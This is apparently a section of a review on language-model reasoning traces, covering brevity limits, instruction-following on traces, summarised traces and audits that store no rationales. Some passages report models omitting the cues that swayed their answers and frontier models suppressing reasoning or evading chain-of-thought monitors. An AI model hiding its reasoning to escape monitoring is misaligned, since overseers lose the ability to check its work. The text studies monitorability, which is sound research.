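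In this test, when the models were prompted to solve the problem within a set number of tokens, the reasoning trace fell from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's response and from 83% to 37% of Qwen3-4B's. Both models also became more likely to leave out the cue that had changed their answer, which made its influence harder to see. Making the models skip the trace nearly doubled how often cues changed their answers.

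Yang and colleagues call these faults "scheming", which is too strong. One of their examples looks like confusion: a model reaches 70, then adds 189 and 385 and answers 777, though the sum is 574. They also calculate the rate of each fault only over answers that a cue or a change of setting altered. Asking for brevity increases the number of these answers, so the rates with and without that instruction are based on different sets of questions.

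Qwen3-8B kept most of its disclosure when Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained it to be brief, but lost some when Yang and colleagues only asked it to be brief. Training may teach a model which parts of its reasoning it can safely drop. The tests also used different questions and cues, which may also explain the difference, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How well models obey limits on their traces

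A limit on the reasoning trace works only if the model follows it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions, each with an instruction about the trace, such as a word limit, a language or a format. On average, the models followed 15.6% of these instructions, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the visible answer. When told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began by discussing the instruction and exceeded the limit in doing so.

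No model wrote its reasoning trace in JSON when told to, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON for its visible answer 75% of the time. So a developer using these models could not have replaced the rationale field with a structured trace. Compliance also fell on harder problems. Fu, Li and colleagues likewise found in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that training for reasoning often makes models worse at following instructions, especially when they write at length.

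Training can make a model follow a length limit. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), models trained with an instruction to think in one sentence averaged 25.5 tokens on questions about what characters in a story believe, compared with 68.6 without the instruction. The shorter average is less than the length of a 30-word rationale. Other models in the study wrote an if-then rule of similar length before answering. The smallest of these often left out the character's perspective even when they answered correctly, so a reader would have learned little from the rule about how the model reached its answer.

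Frontier models have since become better at controlling what they write in a trace. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has much more control over its trace than the earlier Sol and can do more without a trace. TNW (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tries to evade oversight. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of Google DeepMind's safety report, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed.

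The results of Kwon and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Better control makes it easier for developers to budget for a model, because it can follow a word limit. But it also lets the model leave things out of its reasoning, so a reader can infer less from their absence. Anwar and colleagues cite a November 2026 follow-up by OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, as one reason to doubt that monitoring reasoning traces will remain useful, because recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

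In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. An agent developer who cannot see a model's reasoning traces has to rely on such reports.

### Cut traces and summaries

Even without a cap, a long trace can be uninformative. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies 697 traces that led to wrong answers on a task with whole-number answers. In 434 of them, a reader could not derive the model's answer from the visible reasoning. Some traces described the work without doing any arithmetic, some stopped early, some contradicted the answer, and others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting.

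On the hardest items, traces that led to a correct answer had a median of about 2,100 tokens. Traces that gave no number had a median of about 6,400, and nearly all of them ended at the token cap. Correct answers could be just as hard to check, since 30 of the 80 on these items came with no counting in the trace.

For some providers, the "traces" in that study were summaries. Ekekezie (2026) reports in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expose only summaries of reasoning through their APIs. A summary can leave out a step that the model wrote, so if Purple's summary omits White's request, a reader cannot tell whether Purple never mentioned it or the summary left it out. The disclosure scores of Lewis-Lim and colleagues come from raw traces, so they do not show how well a monitor would do with summaries.

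Ekekezie therefore studied the rationales that models from these three companies stated when judging disputes between an AI assistant and an AI grader. In one case, a patient who previously took 15 mg of a drug now takes 20 mg. The assistant proposes 25 mg and says to return to the "previous dose" of 20 mg if side effects occur. The grader wrongly calls this an error because the form lists 15 mg under "Previous Dose".

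The models wrongly sided with the grader in 1,310 trials. In 66% of these, the model never mentioned in its rationale that going back means returning to the dose before the change. In another 33%, the model mentioned this but still followed the label on the form. A developer might add an explanation to fix the first problem and change the rule about labels to fix the second. This distinction depends on the rationales being accurate, which Ekekezie did not test.

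### When the log contains no reason

AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues' test of hiring, lending and medical decisions, stores no reasons. Its schema holds a decision, a score and, in one condition, any request for more information. In another condition, the model is prompted to reason step by step, and in a third, to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, but the pipeline keeps none of that text. Morla and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their paper in which they had stated otherwise.

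The study can measure whether asking for reasoning changes decisions, but not what the reasoning contained or whether the model did any. As a control, it added an instruction of the same length that did not ask for reasoning, to separate the effect of the request from that of a longer prompt.

Even without the missing text, the researchers found that scores depended on the name on otherwise identical profiles in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, all four in hiring. In each of the four, profiles with names that suggested a white man had the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. Such a small shift appears only when someone compares many matched profiles. A rationale for one candidate would probably cite work experience whether or not the name had affected the score.

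The lack of reasons matters more for explaining the difference. The names also signal social class and familiarity, and the decisions alone do not show which signal the models responded to. Stored rationales could suggest which signal to vary next. But adding a rationale field could change the scores, just as asking for a reason changed some answers in the housing survey. A developer could check for this by running the audit with and without the field and comparing the scores.
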